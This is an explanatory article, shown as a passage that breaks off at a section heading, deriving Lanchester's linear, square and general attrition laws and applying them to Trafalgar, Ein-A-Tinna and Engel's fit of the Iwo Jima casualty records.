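# Lanchester's laws of attrition and the weight of numbers in conflict, from battles to AI copies

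## The linear law and the square law

Lanchester's laws are two mathematical rules for how two opposing forces wear each other down. Both relate the size of a force and the quality of its fighters to the losses it inflicts, and so to who wins. Under the linear law, a force's strength grows in proportion to its numbers, while under the square law it grows with the square of its numbers, so doubling the force makes it four times as strong. Which law applies depends mostly on whether many fighters can attack one opponent at the same time. The laws began as military theory, but people have since applied them to guerrilla wars, ant colonies and drone swarms, and more speculatively to AI systems that can copy themselves.

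### Where the laws came from

The laws are named after Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who sat on the Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916) collects articles he wrote for the journal *Engineering* between September and December 1914. The book is about how aeroplanes would change war, and the square law appears in it as a digression. Every military authority agreed that a commander should concentrate his forces, but Lanchester thought that writers on the subject had confused singleness of purpose with the massing of men and guns. He thought the effect of massing, at least, could be worked out by arithmetic.

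Lanchester started by contrasting old weapons with new ones. In a sword fight, each man usually faces one opponent, so a general who brings twice as many soldiers does not get twice as many fighting at once. With rifles, a thousand men can all shoot at the same five hundred, so each man in the smaller force comes under much heavier fire than each man in the larger one.

Osipov (1995), in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*, arrived at the same equations in Russia. The paper first appeared in five parts in the journal *Voenniy Sbornik* between June and October 1915; 1995 is the date of the English translation. The translators, Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, could find out nothing about Osipov, not even his full first name. They believe he worked without knowledge of Lanchester, and they credit him with the first published formulas for the size of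 each force at every moment of the fight.

Two American naval officers had worked on the problem even earlier. Jehu Valentine Chase used calculus to reach similar results in a 1902 staff paper, which remained secret until 1972. Bradley Fiske set out the essential idea in his essay "American Naval Policy", which modelled a fight in rounds instead of continuously and won the Naval Institute's prize for 1905. A letter to the editor, *The Fiske Model of Warfare*, later drew attention to how far the essay had anticipated Lanchester.

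### Deriving the square law

Suppose a red force of R units fights a green force of G units. A unit is whatever one counts as a single fighter, such as a soldier, a ship or an aircraft. While it has targets in view, each red unit destroys green units at a rate r, and each green unit destroys red units at a rate g. These rates are the effectiveness of the units.

Both sides use aimed fire: every unit picks a visible target and moves on to the next one when that target is out of action. Red's losses then depend on how many greens are shooting and how well they shoot. They do not depend on how many reds there are to hit, because a green rifleman can aim at only one of them at a time. In the notation of MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, the attrition on the two sides, meaning the loss of units as the fight goes on, follows

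dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

where dR/dt is the rate at which the number of reds changes, and the minus sign means that it falls.

To find the winner one does not need to know how long anything takes. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time altogether:

dR/dG = gG / rR

Multiplying out gives rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides turns this into ½rR² = ½gG² plus some constant, and doubling everything leaves

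rR² − gG² = constant.

In a short time dt, red loses gG dt units, which lowers rR² by 2rR × gG dt. Green loses rR dt units, which lowers gG² by 2gG × rR dt. The two reductions are equal, so the difference between rR² and gG² stays constant.

Red's fighting strength is rR², its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, and green's is gG². If red starts with the greater strength, the difference rR² − gG² is positive and must stay positive. Red therefore cannot reach zero first, because that would make the difference negative. If both sides fight until one has nobody left, the side that starts with the greater fighting strength wins.

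Osipov worked through an example with 1,000 riflemen against 800, in which each man puts one enemy out of action every 25 units of time. In the first unit, the larger side loses 32 men and the smaller side 40. They lose 30 and 39 in the second, and 29 and 38 in the third. That leaves 909 men against 683, and the ratio of larger to smaller has risen from 1.25 to 1.33. Each loss on the weaker side removes a rifle that would have caused losses on the stronger side, so the stronger side's lead keeps growing. If the fight continues until the smaller side has no men left, the larger side still has 600, because 1,000² − 800² = 600².

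(Strictly, rR² − gG² is not quite constant when the fight goes in rounds. MacKay shows that it shrinks by a factor of 1 − rg each time. At Osipov's rates that is 0.16 per cent per round, which is too little to matter.)

Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, state the law as a theorem and also give the full solution over time. With R₀ and G₀ for the starting numbers, it is

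R(t) = R₀ cosh(√(gr) t) − G₀ √(g/r) sinh(√(gr) t)

and the same with the letters exchanged for green; cosh and sinh are the hyperbolic cosine and sine, which are sums and differences of a growing and a shrinking exponential. They point out a defect. If one lets the equations run on after the losing side has reached zero, its numbers become negative and the winner's start to rise, eventually without limit. One has to stop the clock by hand when the first side runs out.

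The time it takes to destroy the weaker side depends heavily on how even the fight is. At Osipov's rates, 1,000 men need about 14 units of time to destroy 500, but about 27 to destroy 800. If two forces had exactly equal fighting strength, both would keep shrinking but neither would ever reach zero.

### Why twice the numbers offset four times the effectiveness

If red has twice as many units as green, then R = 2G, so red's fighting strength is r × (2G)² = 4rG² and green's is gG². These are equal when g = 4r, so a green unit has to be four times as effective as a red one for green to match red.

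This is because a smaller force has two disadvantages. Suppose again that 500 greens face 1,000 reds. Two reds aim at every green, so a green unit lasts only half as long as it would in an even fight and fires half as many shots. Green must also destroy two reds for every unit of its own. Since each green unit has half as many shots to destroy twice as many targets, it must be four times as effective as a red unit for the two sides to be evenly matched.

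To illustrate the square law, Lanchester supposed that one machine gunner could do as much damage in a given time as 16 riflemen, and asked how many gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen. The answer is 250, not the 63 or so that dividing 1,000 by 16 suggests. The enemy's fire is spread over a quarter as many men, so each gunner receives four times as much fire as a rifleman would and survives a quarter as long. Because he does damage at 16 times the rate for a quarter of the time, he does four times as much in total as a rifleman would.

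### Two routes to the linear law

Duels are the simplest case. In an unbroken line of swordsmen each man fights one opponent, and the surplus men on the larger side wait until somebody in front of them falls. The number of duels in progress at any moment is therefore the size of the smaller force, written min(R, G). The lecture notes *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* express this, following a 1993 paper by Franks and Partridge, as

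dR/dt = −g min(R, G)

dG/dt = −r min(R, G)

Dividing one equation by the other cancels the number of duels and leaves dR/dG = g/r. So r dR = g dG, and integrating gives

rR − gG = constant.

Under the linear law, fighting strength is effectiveness times numbers, with no squaring, so a side outnumbered two to one needs only twice the effectiveness to break even. If the fighters are equally effective, one green dies on average for each red, however many others wait behind the line. Lanchester noted that this is not perfectly true near the end, when several men will attack the last few survivors of the losing side.

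The other route has nothing to do with swords. It is area fire, which means shooting into a region without seeing the targets, as when artillery searches a ridge at long range. How much a gun destroys now depends on how many enemies happen to be in the region. Each green gun takes out a fixed fraction of the reds there per unit of time, where a rifleman with a clear view takes out a fixed number. If g and r stand for these fractions, then

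dR/dt = −gGR

dG/dt = −rRG

The product RG occurs in both equations, so it cancels when one is divided by the other, as the number of duels did, and rR − gG again stays constant. Under area fire, a force that doubles in size fires twice as many shells but also has twice as many of its own people standing where the enemy's shells land, so the two effects offset each other.

MacKay calculates the fraction of an enemy force that a gun destroys by dividing the gun's effectiveness by the area over which the enemy has spread out, so a force that spreads over twice the area halves its opponent's fighting strength. That is a reason to hide guns or tanks along the edge of a wood and fire from there at an enemy in plain view. Such a fight obeys neither law exactly, because the hidden side uses aimed fire and the exposed side uses area fire.

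Lanchester found the result for area fire somewhat unexpected. He gave it less than a page and never used the phrase "linear law", which later writers introduced.

The two laws differ in how fast a shooter finds his next target, and "aimed fire" and "area fire" are just convenient labels. The lecture notes explain this using work by Karr from 1983. If targets are plentiful or easy to spot, each shooter finds them at a constant rate, which leads to the square law. If they are few or well hidden, he finds them at a rate proportional to how many are left, and even careful aimed fire then follows the linear law. Area fire can also follow the square law, if the force under bombardment closes up as it shrinks and so keeps its density constant.

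### The same forces under both laws

Suppose 1,000 red units fight 500 equally effective green units until one side is wiped out. Under the square law, √(1,000² − 500²) = √750,000, or about 866, red units survive, so red loses about 134. Under the linear law, 1,000 − 500 = 500 red units survive, so red loses as many as green does. Red wins in both cases, but it loses nearly four times as many units under the linear law.

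The winner can also depend on which law applies. Suppose the 500 greens are three times as effective as the 1,000 reds, a case that MacKay works through for aimed fire. Under the square law, red's fighting strength is 1,000² = 1,000,000 and green's is 3 × 500² = 750,000, so red wins with 500 units left. Under the linear law, red's strength is 1,000 and green's is 3 × 500 = 1,500, so green wins with about 167 units left.

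A commander may therefore be able to influence which law governs the fight. Lanchester imagined 100 machine gunners, each again worth 16 riflemen, against 1,200 men with ordinary rifles. At long range, with each side firing at a stretch of front, the gunners have a strength of 1,600 to the riflemen's 1,200, and the riflemen lose 16 men for every gunner they hit. Their best course is to rush forward until they can pick out individual gunners. Even if half of them fall on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 600² = 360,000 against the gunners' 16 × 100² = 160,000. It may therefore be necessary, "at all costs", to get close to so deadly a weapon. This calculation makes the large assumption that the riflemen lose no more than half their number while crossing the open ground.

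### What has to be true

The derivation of the square law assumes that all units on both sides are in range of each other and able to shoot. It also assumes that shooters notice at once when a target is out of action and switch to another, and that fire spreads evenly over the surviving enemies. The units on each side must be alike, and their effectiveness must stay constant. Neither side can receive reinforcements or withdraw, and the fight must continue until one side has no units left. The numbers must also be large enough for averages to be meaningful.

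The assumption about range helps the larger side most, and crowding can break it. MacKay gives an example in which red has a great many poor units and green a few excellent ones. Early in the fight, greens have targets everywhere but most reds cannot reach a green, so the fire each green receives no longer grows with the number of reds. With 1,000 reds and 100 greens, each green 50 times as effective as a red, the square law favours red by 1,000,000 to 500,000. In MacKay's crowded version, red is down to about 82 units by the time green is down to 50, and green then wins easily under either law. Both sides use aimed fire throughout, but the opening phase depends on the linear law's comparison, 50 × 100 against 1,000.

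Slow recognition of kills also pushes a battle toward the linear law. A soldier who cannot tell a dead enemy from a live one wastes a growing share of his shots as the dead pile up, so his rate of success falls with the number of living targets, as the linear law requires. Uneven fire is wasteful too, because ten men who all shoot at the same opponent destroy only one. A large force has more fire to waste in these ways than a small one, so the larger side is usually hurt more when the square law's assumptions fail. The square law is therefore probably best read as an upper limit on what numbers can do in a fight by attrition.

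Joshua Epstein, whose objections the lecture notes summarise, criticised these models for leaving out retreat. An army under heavy fire can give up ground to reduce its losses, but in Lanchester's equations it never does. He also objected that the models have no diminishing returns. Under the square law, the number of enemies destroyed for each unit lost rises in proportion to the force ratio (the number of units on one side divided by the number on the other), as if a tenth attacker could always find as good a place to shoot from as the first.

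Real battles mostly stop early. Osipov put the breaking point at roughly 20 per cent casualties. His translators regard that figure as long discredited as a general rule, but it is enough to illustrate the difference between the laws. If the 500 greens in the example with equal units give up after losing 100, red has lost 46 under the square law and 100 under the linear law. Red's losses still differ by a factor of about two, but the contrast between 866 and 500 survivors appears only in a fight to the finish.

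Lanchester knew that his equations leave out morale, leadership and luck. He replied that everyone already compares armies by counting them, and that counting is also mathematics, only cruder. This is a fair defence of calculating in general, but it does not show that a given battle meets the conditions for the square law.

### What counts as a unit

Lanchester counted soldiers in an infantry fight, gun batteries in an artillery duel, capital ships in a fleet action and aircraft in an air battle. Under the square law, this choice of unit might seem decisive, because counting an army of 1,000 soldiers as 100 squads of ten divides its number by ten and the square of that number by a hundred.

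MacKay shows that grouping green's soldiers into squads of ten does not change the result. A squad destroys enemies ten times as fast as a single soldier, so green's effectiveness rises from g to 10g, and its fighting strength becomes 10g × (G/10)² = gG²/10. The reds have to hit ten men to destroy one squad, which reduces their effectiveness from r to r/10 and their fighting strength to rR²/10. Both strengths fall to a tenth, so the side that was ahead is still ahead. The argument holds only if a squad fights no better than ten separate soldiers. Ten men who protect each other may be harder to kill than ten men on their own, and then grouping does affect the outcome, by lowering the reds' effectiveness.

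To calculate the strength of a mixed force under the square law, one squares the number of units and multiplies by their average effectiveness. In MacKay's example, a force has 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, and each tank has 30 times the fighting power of a soldier. The 1,020 units have an average effectiveness of 1,600/1,020, so the force's strength is 1,632,000. A common mistake is to convert the tanks into equivalent soldiers, as some instructors would, and square the resulting 1,600. This treats the tanks' extra quality as extra numbers and gives 2,560,000, which overstates the force's strength by more than half. Even the correct figure assumes that enemy fire falls on tanks and soldiers in proportion to their numbers and destroys a tank as easily as a man. Lanchester's own rule for mixed forces was to add the square roots of the individual strengths and square the sum, but MacKay, following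 an earlier article by Lepingwell, rejects it.

An army's roster includes drivers, cooks and reserves who are not in the firing line. Osipov's historical sources gave only roster numbers, but he estimated that using them instead of the numbers in action would change the calculated casualties by no more than 3 per cent, provided that both armies had the same organisation. MacKay asks how many people an army should keep out of the line. If the fighters' effectiveness rises in proportion to the number of supporters behind each of them, the best division is half fighters and half supporters.

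### The general form

Nothing obliges a real fight to follow one law or the other exactly. The American analyst Jerome Bracken proposed equations in 1995 that contain both as special cases:

dR/dt = −g R^q G^p

dG/dt = −r R^p G^q

The exponent p measures how strongly a side's losses depend on the number of enemies shooting at it, and q how strongly they depend on its own numbers, that is, on how many targets it offers. The same steps as before, dividing, separating and integrating, give

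rR^α − gG^α = constant, with α = 1 + p − q.

The exponent α is the power to which a side's numbers are raised to calculate its fighting strength. Aimed fire has p = 1 and q = 0, so α = 2. Area fire has p = q = 1, so α = 1. MacKay's article misprints this last value as 0, though his own formula gives 1. Duels along a front of fixed width have p = q = 0, so α = 1 again. Who wins depends on p and q only through the difference between them, though their separate values affect how quickly that side wins.

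When p = 0 and q = 1, a side loses units in proportion to its own numbers, regardless of the enemy's. Then α = 0, and integration gives logarithms instead of powers, which is why this case is called the logarithmic law. Each force shrinks by a fixed percentage per unit of time, and the percentage is smaller for the side with the more effective units.

In general, a side outnumbered n to one needs n^α times the enemy's effectiveness to break even:

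| α | Outnumbered 2 to 1 | Outnumbered 3 to 1 | Outnumbered 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 32 |
| 1 (linear law) | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 0 (logarithmic law) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The break-even ratio is the force ratio at which neither side has the advantage. A side facing units 100 times as effective as its own needs ten times as many units to break even under the square law, and a hundred times as many under the linear law.

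The exponents 1 and 0 in the original equations came from assumptions about what soldiers do, whereas analysts using Bracken's more general equations normally choose p and q to match the casualty records. MacKay warns that moving away from clear assumptions is "always a dangerous path". Osipov had already done so to a small extent in 1915, when he compared his formulas with 38 battles of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and found that an exponent of 1.5 fitted the totals better than the 2 he had derived.

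## Nelson's plan for Trafalgar and the value of concentration

Under the square law, a force is weaker when its parts fight separately. An army of 1,000 has a strength of 1,000², or 1,000,000, but two armies of 500 that meet the same enemy one after the other have a combined strength of only 500² + 500², or 500,000. Lanchester gave the example of an army of 50,000 that fights two equally well-armed armies of 40,000 and 30,000. If it meets the army of 40,000 first, it wins with 30,000 men left, which is just enough for an even fight with the other. If the two smaller armies join first, their 70,000 men have nearly twice the strength of the 50,000.

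Under the linear law, only the total matters. The army of 50,000 faces 70,000 men either way, and it loses.

### The memorandum of October 1805

Lanchester's main historical example was the Battle of Trafalgar, in which a British fleet under Horatio Nelson defeated the combined fleets of France and Spain on 21 October 1805. Twelve days earlier, Nelson had sent his captains a secret memorandum setting out his plan of attack. He expected to have 40 ships of the line (the large warships that did most of the fighting) against the enemy's 46.

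In a traditional battle, the two fleets would have sailed in parallel lines and fought ship to ship. Lanchester calculated that the British would have had a strength of 40² = 1,600 against 46² = 2,116. If all the ships were equally good and both sides fought to the end, the British would have lost every ship and the enemy would have had about 23 left (√516).

In Lanchester's reading of the plan, Nelson would instead cut the enemy's line in the middle. Two columns of 16 ships would attack the 23 ships in the rear half, while a squadron of eight kept the front half busy. The sums are:

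British: 32² + 8² = 1,024 + 64 = 1,088

French and Spanish: 23² + 23² = 529 + 529 = 1,058

The figures are correct. The 32 ships destroy the rear half and have about 22.2 left. The other eight are all lost, but they reduce the front half from 23 ships to about 21.6. The British then win the last fight with about 5.5 ships (√30) left. The plan therefore turns a crushing defeat into a nearly even fight, with the British ahead by less than 3 per cent.

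Most of the benefit comes from keeping the front half of the enemy's line out of the main fight, but detaching eight ships to hold off those 23 would have reduced British strength by almost a third. If the front half had stayed away without being held off, Nelson could have used all 40 ships against each half in turn, with a strength of 1,600 against 1,058.

The calculation also depends on the square law, which a traditional battle between parallel lines may not have followed. If each ship mostly fights the one opposite, the battle is closer to a set of duels, so the linear law gives 40 against 46 with or without the plan. Lanchester recognised that the cannon's range of 1,000 to 1,200 yards limited how many ships could fire at one target. He thought ships could still concentrate their fire well enough when the odds were no worse than about two to one.

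### What Nelson wrote and what happened

Nelson set out two plans in *Letters and Dispatches of Horatio Nelson*, neither of which divided the enemy into halves of 23. If the enemy was upwind, his whole fleet of 40 would attack the 26 ships in the centre and rear, and then fight the 20 at the front. Under Lanchester's square law, this gives the British a strength of 1,600 against 1,076, which is much better for them than the version Lanchester analysed.

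If the British were upwind, Nelson's second in command, Cuthbert Collingwood, would take 16 ships against the last 12 in the enemy's line. Nelson would use the other 24 to stop the remaining 34 from interfering. If all these ships had fought to the finish in their separate groups, the British would have lost, by 16² + 24² = 832 to 12² + 34² = 1,300. But Nelson expected to beat the rear before the ships at the front could turn round and come back to help.

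Lanchester found it remarkable that 32 is so close to 23 × √2, the number of ships needed to beat two groups of 23 in turn. He suggested that Nelson must have had "some equivalent basis" for his figures, though he allowed that experience might have led to the same ones. Nelson's own rule of thumb is evidence against this suggestion. According to a footnote in WTJ's *Nelson's Letters and Dispatches*, an online edition of his papers, he wrote in the margin that the British should be a quarter superior to the ships they cut off. Under the square law, a quarter more ships gives 1.25², or about 1.56, times the strength, but beating two equal halves in turn takes twice the strength of one half. The evidence better supports Lanchester on the holding squadron. Royal Museums Greenwich has a rough sketch, probably from 1805, in which Nelson drew two divisions cutting the enemy's line while a third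 ranges alongside part of it.

At Trafalgar the British had 27 ships against 33, slightly worse odds than Nelson had planned for. He attacked in two columns with no separate holding squadron, but the wind was so light that the ships at the front of the enemy's line could not get back in time. Collingwood cut the line about a third of the way from the rear and Nelson just ahead of the centre, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *The Battle of Trafalgar, 21 October 1805*. The light wind also made the British ships arrive one by one, so the leaders of both columns were at first outnumbered by the enemies around them, which was the opposite of what Nelson wanted.

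The British lost no ships, while the enemy lost 18, of which 17 were captured and one burned. This is far more one-sided than concentration alone can explain. Even if all 27 British ships had fought one half of the enemy and then the other, the square law would have left them with about 14. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Battle of Trafalgar* credits Nelson's planning but also his crews' faster and more accurate gunnery. Lanchester's calculation treats all ships as equal, so Trafalgar illustrates the square law well but is a poor test of it.

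Lanchester was more interested in the navy of his own day. He calculated that if Britain had to keep its battle fleet in two equal parts, too far apart to help each other, it would need about 40 per cent more ships to be as safe. *Weight of Shell Must Tell* (MacKay, Price and Wood, 2016) describes how the smaller German navy hoped to exploit the same effect by isolating and destroying part of the British Grand Fleet, then fighting the rest on equal or better terms. In June 1916, two weeks after the Battle of Jutland, the Grand Fleet's commander, John Jellicoe, wrote to Lanchester that the square law had "become famous" among his officers.

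Naval writers of the period also saw a large advantage in firing first. A fleet that shoots for a few minutes before the enemy replies begins the exchange of fire with better odds, which the square law then magnifies.

### Defeating a divided force

A force can win by dividing its enemy even when it would lose to the enemy's whole force. MacKay illustrates this with 500 greens, each three times as effective as a red, against 1,000 reds. Under the square law, the greens would lose to all the reds together, because their fighting strength is 750,000 against the reds' 1,000,000.

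Now suppose the greens can fight the reds in two groups of 500, one after the other. In the first fight, green's strength is 750,000 against 250,000, so green wins with a strength of 500,000 left, or about 408 units. In the second, it beats another 250,000 and has 250,000 left, or about 289 units. Green has destroyed a force that would have defeated it if the two groups had fought together, and it still has 58 per cent of its units.

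If red arrives in N equal groups, each has a strength of r(R₀/N)², and N of these add up to rR₀²/N. The number of greens left at the end, G_F, is given by

gG_F² = gG₀² − rR₀²/N

Splitting red into N parts therefore divides its fighting strength by N. To compensate, red needs N times the effectiveness or √N times the numbers, so a force that arrives in four groups must be twice as large to match one that arrives together.

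Green must stay together, and the rest of the red force must stay out of reach while green fights each group. MacKay points out that if both sides split in half and fight two identical battles at the same time, the outcome is the same as in one big battle.

### Narrow ground

Lanchester quoted Macaulay's lines about three men who stop a thousand in a narrow path. He thought the lines no longer applied, because thousands of modern guns can fire at a single target, but he made an exception for small forces that are hidden or dug in.

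Narrow ground can still matter with modern weapons. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, cite the battle of Ein-A-Tinna in 1982, where six Syrian tanks beat 30 Israeli ones. The Syrians had chosen a place where the terrain forced the Israelis into a single column, so the six tanks faced one at a time. The three researchers modelled how such restrictions alter the square law.

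Suppose red has R₀ units but room for only M of them to fight. The others wait out of danger, and one moves up whenever red loses a fighter. While red still has reserves, the equations are

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rM

Green's fire works as before, but red's no longer depends on its total numbers. For each unit that red loses during this stage, green's strength gG² falls by 2rM. Red can lose R₀ − M units in this way, and its last M units then fight an ordinary square-law battle with a strength of rM². Altogether, red's strength is

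2rM(R₀ − M) + rM² = r(2MR₀ − M²)

If M is fixed, this grows only in proportion to R₀. On a road one tank wide, the larger side's strength therefore follows something like the linear law, while the tanks waiting at the end of the road still get the full benefit of the square law.

With one tank fighting at a time, the 30 Israeli tanks have a strength of 2 × 30 − 1 = 59, compared with 900 in open country. The six Syrian tanks have a strength of 36. If all the tanks were equally effective, the Israelis would need about 19 to break even instead of six. With 30, the model predicts that they would still have won, with 12 tanks left. The terrain greatly reduced the value of their numbers, but it does not fully explain the result.

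The loss is smaller when only a fixed share μ of the force can fight at once. Red then keeps a fraction μ(2 − μ) of its normal strength, so a force that can use only half its units at once keeps three quarters. It would keep half if it fought as two separate groups. The single force keeps more because reserves replace losses immediately, so the number of units in action stays constant for longer.

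This affects whether a commander should ask for more tanks or more room for them to fight. If only three of ten tanks can fight at once, their strength is 2 × 3 × 10 − 3² = 51. An eleventh tank in reserve raises it to 57, but room for a fourth tank at the front raises it to 64. If six of the ten can already fight, an extra tank adds more strength than extra room. Atkinson and colleagues find that the better choice changes when half the force can fight, provided the enemy can aim its fire accurately.

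### Shooting at the wrong targets

A side also wastes its numbers if it cannot tell which enemies it has already destroyed. In the simplest version of the model, red knows where all the greens were at the start and keeps firing at those places at random, whether the greens there are alive or dead. Only a fraction G/G₀ of its fire is useful, so

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR × G/G₀

Dividing and integrating as before shows that the two sides are evenly matched when gG₀² = ½rR₀². Red's ignorance cuts its fighting strength by exactly half, which it can make up for by doubling its effectiveness or having 1.41 times as many units.

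The starting numbers still count by their squares, even though red's success falls as its targets disappear, as it does under the linear law. This is because all of red's fire is useful at the start of the battle, however many greens there are. If neither side can recognise its kills, the two penalties cancel out.

Decoys and cover weaken red further. If half of the places red fires at never contained a green, red's strength halves again, to a quarter.

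Even a little information helps a lot. If red can aim a tenth of its fire only at live targets, it keeps about 60 per cent of its strength instead of 50, and if it can aim half its fire this way, it keeps 81 per cent. Once a side has some ability to recognise targets, more units or better weapons usually help more than improving that ability further. Atkinson and colleagues compare an extra percentage point of well-directed fire with 1 per cent more units, and find that the units help more once the share of well-directed fire passes about 3 per cent.

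The outcome at Ein-A-Tinna could have been reversed if the Israeli crews had been unable to tell which Syrian tanks they had already knocked out. Their strength would have fallen from 59 to 29.5, and the Syrians' 36 would have been enough to win. This is only a possible explanation, since the model does not show what the crews could see.

### Giving up early

A larger force gets less out of its numbers if it is unwilling to lose many of them. Suppose red withdraws when a fraction β of its units remains, while green fights to the end. Red leaves the battle with rβ²R₀² of its strength unused, so it uses only 1 − β² of the total. An army that withdraws after losing half its units has used three quarters of its strength, and one that withdraws after losing a fifth has used only 36 per cent.

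In the single-column version of Ein-A-Tinna, with equal tanks and perfect aim, the Israelis have to lose 18 tanks to win. If they were willing to lose no more than ten, the Syrians would hold the position.

Withdrawal changes the break-even ratio only when one side is willing to lose a larger fraction of its force than the other. If both sides would withdraw at the same fraction β of their initial strength, the factor 1 − β² applies to both and cancels.

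The table shows how each restriction affects a side whose units are as effective as the enemy's. The enemy is unrestricted, and if this side were too, the break-even ratio would be 1.

| Restriction on one side | Share of fighting strength it keeps | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives in two equal groups, one after the other | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Arrives in four equal groups | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Can use only half its units at once | 0.75 | 1.15 |
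| Can use only a tenth of its units at once | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| Cannot recognise its kills | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Cannot recognise its kills, and half the targets are false | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Withdraws after losing half its units | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Withdraws after losing a fifth of its units | 0.36 | 1.67 |

The restrictions also combine. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of a force that can use only a third of its units at once, cannot recognise its kills and withdraws when a quarter of its units remain. These limits leave it with about 25 per cent of its strength, so it needs twice the enemy's numbers to break even. If slightly more than half of its targets were also false, it would need three times the enemy's numbers.

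A traditional rule of thumb is that it takes three attackers to match one defender. One suggested explanation is that restrictions of this kind favor defenders, who can choose the ground and hide, while attackers often have to come down a road. This is plausible, but many other combinations would give two to one or five to one, so the model does not show that three is the right number.

### A small, superior force among plentiful targets

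MacKay's model of crowding, in which most of a large red force cannot reach the few excellent greens it faces, has the equations

dR/dt = −gG × R/R₀

dG/dt = −rG

The greens find targets easily at first, and less easily as the reds thin out. Each green comes under the fire of the equivalent of one red, so green's numbers shrink by a steady percentage, and when half of them are gone the number of reds is

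R = R₀ exp(−½ gG₀/rR₀)

Under the linear law, gG₀/rR₀ is the ratio of green's strength to red's. If it is much greater than 1, red collapses while green still has half its units, even if red is far stronger under the square law.

This applies only to the early part of the battle. As the reds become fewer, a larger share of them can reach a green, and MacKay notes that the usual equations for aimed fire then apply again, under which green may still lose. For example, if 1,000 reds fight 100 greens that are each 20 times as effective, red is down to about 368 by the time green is down to 50, so green has lost the smaller share of its force. But if the square law applies from then on, red's strength is about 135,000 against green's 50,000, and red wins.

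If the changeover comes at that point, the greens need to be about 27 times as effective as the reds to break even, compared with ten times under the linear law and 100 times under the square law. The exact figure depends on when the crowding ends, which MacKay's model does not specify, but a more effective force outnumbered ten to one could have a much better chance than the square law implies if most of its enemies have to wait to fight.

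## Iwo Jima and the first close fit of the square law

Testing the square law requires a count of the units in action as a battle goes on, and only totals are available for Trafalgar. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, used a better case, the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) describes the paper as one of the first attempts to check the equations against real casualties. Iwo Jima has since become a standard example. The textbook *Differential Equations and Their Applications* gives it a section, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, used it to test a model borrowed from physics.

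### The battle and its records

Iwo Jima is a small volcanic island south of Tokyo, which the Americans wanted as an air base. Three Marine divisions attacked it on 19 February 1945, and the fighting lasted 36 days. The Japanese had spent months preparing caves, bunkers and minefields, and most fought to the death. Marine Corps University's *Keystone Battle Brief* (2016) calls Iwo Jima the first battle of the war in which American casualties exceeded those of the Japanese garrison. RealClearHistory's *Detailed Planning and Violent Execution* (2023) puts casualties in the American assault units at 24,053, including 6,140 dead, against about 22,000 Japanese killed.

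Engel's casualty figures come from an official history that Clifford Morehouse published in 1946. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022), a master's thesis held by the US Defense Technical Information Center, lists the numbers from the same source day by day. The Americans began with 54,000 men on the day of the landing (day 0) and added 6,000 on day 3 and 13,000 on day 6. The number still in action, excluding the killed, wounded and missing, peaked at 66,150 on day 6 and ended at 52,135. The resulting total of 20,865 losses is about 3,000 lower than RealClearHistory's, so the records are uncertain.

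No daily record exists for the Japanese. Engel knew only that they had about 21,500 men at the start and almost none at the end.

### How Engel fitted the equations

Engel used the ordinary equations for aimed fire, with one extra term for the American landings:

dM/dt = P(t) − AN

dN/dt = −BM

M is the number of Americans in action, N the number of Japanese, and P(t) the number of Americans who land per day. A is the daily effectiveness of a Japanese soldier, and B is that of an American. The Japanese equation has no term like P(t), because nobody reinforced or evacuated the Japanese.

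He estimated B first. If every American puts B Japanese out of action per day, total Japanese losses must equal B times the sum of the daily American strengths. Over 36 days that sum is about 2.03 million, so B = 21,500 / 2,030,000, or 0.0106.

Engel used B and the recorded American strengths to calculate how many Japanese troops should have been left on each day. He then divided American casualties by the sum of these daily strengths, which gave A = 0.0544. For this step he stopped at day 28, when the American command declared the island secure, because he thought the later fighting would be of a different kind.

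Finally, he put both values into the equations and calculated American strength from the start:

| Day | Americans in action, recorded | Americans in action, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52,839 | 52,830 |
| 2 | 50,945 | 51,692 |
| 6 | 66,150 | 66,447 |
| 13 | 59,544 | 60,357 |
| 20 | 56,055 | 55,999 |
| 28 | 52,730 | 52,972 |
| 36 | 52,135 | 51,916 |

The two columns never differ by more than about 1.5 per cent on any day of the battle. Engel judged the fit by eye and thought it good. Samz (1972) revised the data in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* and found that the equations still fitted closely, so the result does not depend on the exact landing times.

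### A Japanese defender against an American attacker

By Engel's estimates, a Japanese soldier put one American out of action every 18 days, while an American took 94 days to put one Japanese soldier out of action. Each defender was about five times as effective as each attacker. Under the square law, the Americans needed to outnumber the Japanese by more than the square root of that ratio, about 2.3, to win. The first landing alone gave them a force ratio of 2.5. They would have won without reinforcements, but with only about 23,000 of their 54,000 men left. The 19,000 who landed later therefore reduced total American losses by about 10,000.

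Five to one seems plausible for men in bunkers against men on open ground, but the ratio also includes the effect of American ships, aircraft and artillery, which bombarded the island throughout the battle. All the Japanese killed by that bombardment are counted in the equations as killed by the troops ashore.

More importantly, the factor of five depends on the square law being true. Each side lost about 21,000 men. Under the linear law, equal losses mean equal effectiveness, and when Stymfal fitted that law to the battle, the two sides' effectiveness values came out within about 1 per cent of each other. Under the square law, each Japanese defender must have been about five times as effective as an American for the Japanese to inflict equal losses while outnumbered.

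Engel (1963), in *Combat Effectiveness of Allied and German Troops*, later calculated the effectiveness of the soldiers who fought on Crete and compared it with his results for Iwo Jima. The study assumed Lanchester's law without testing it, so its figures also depend on the law.

### Why the close fit proves less than it seems

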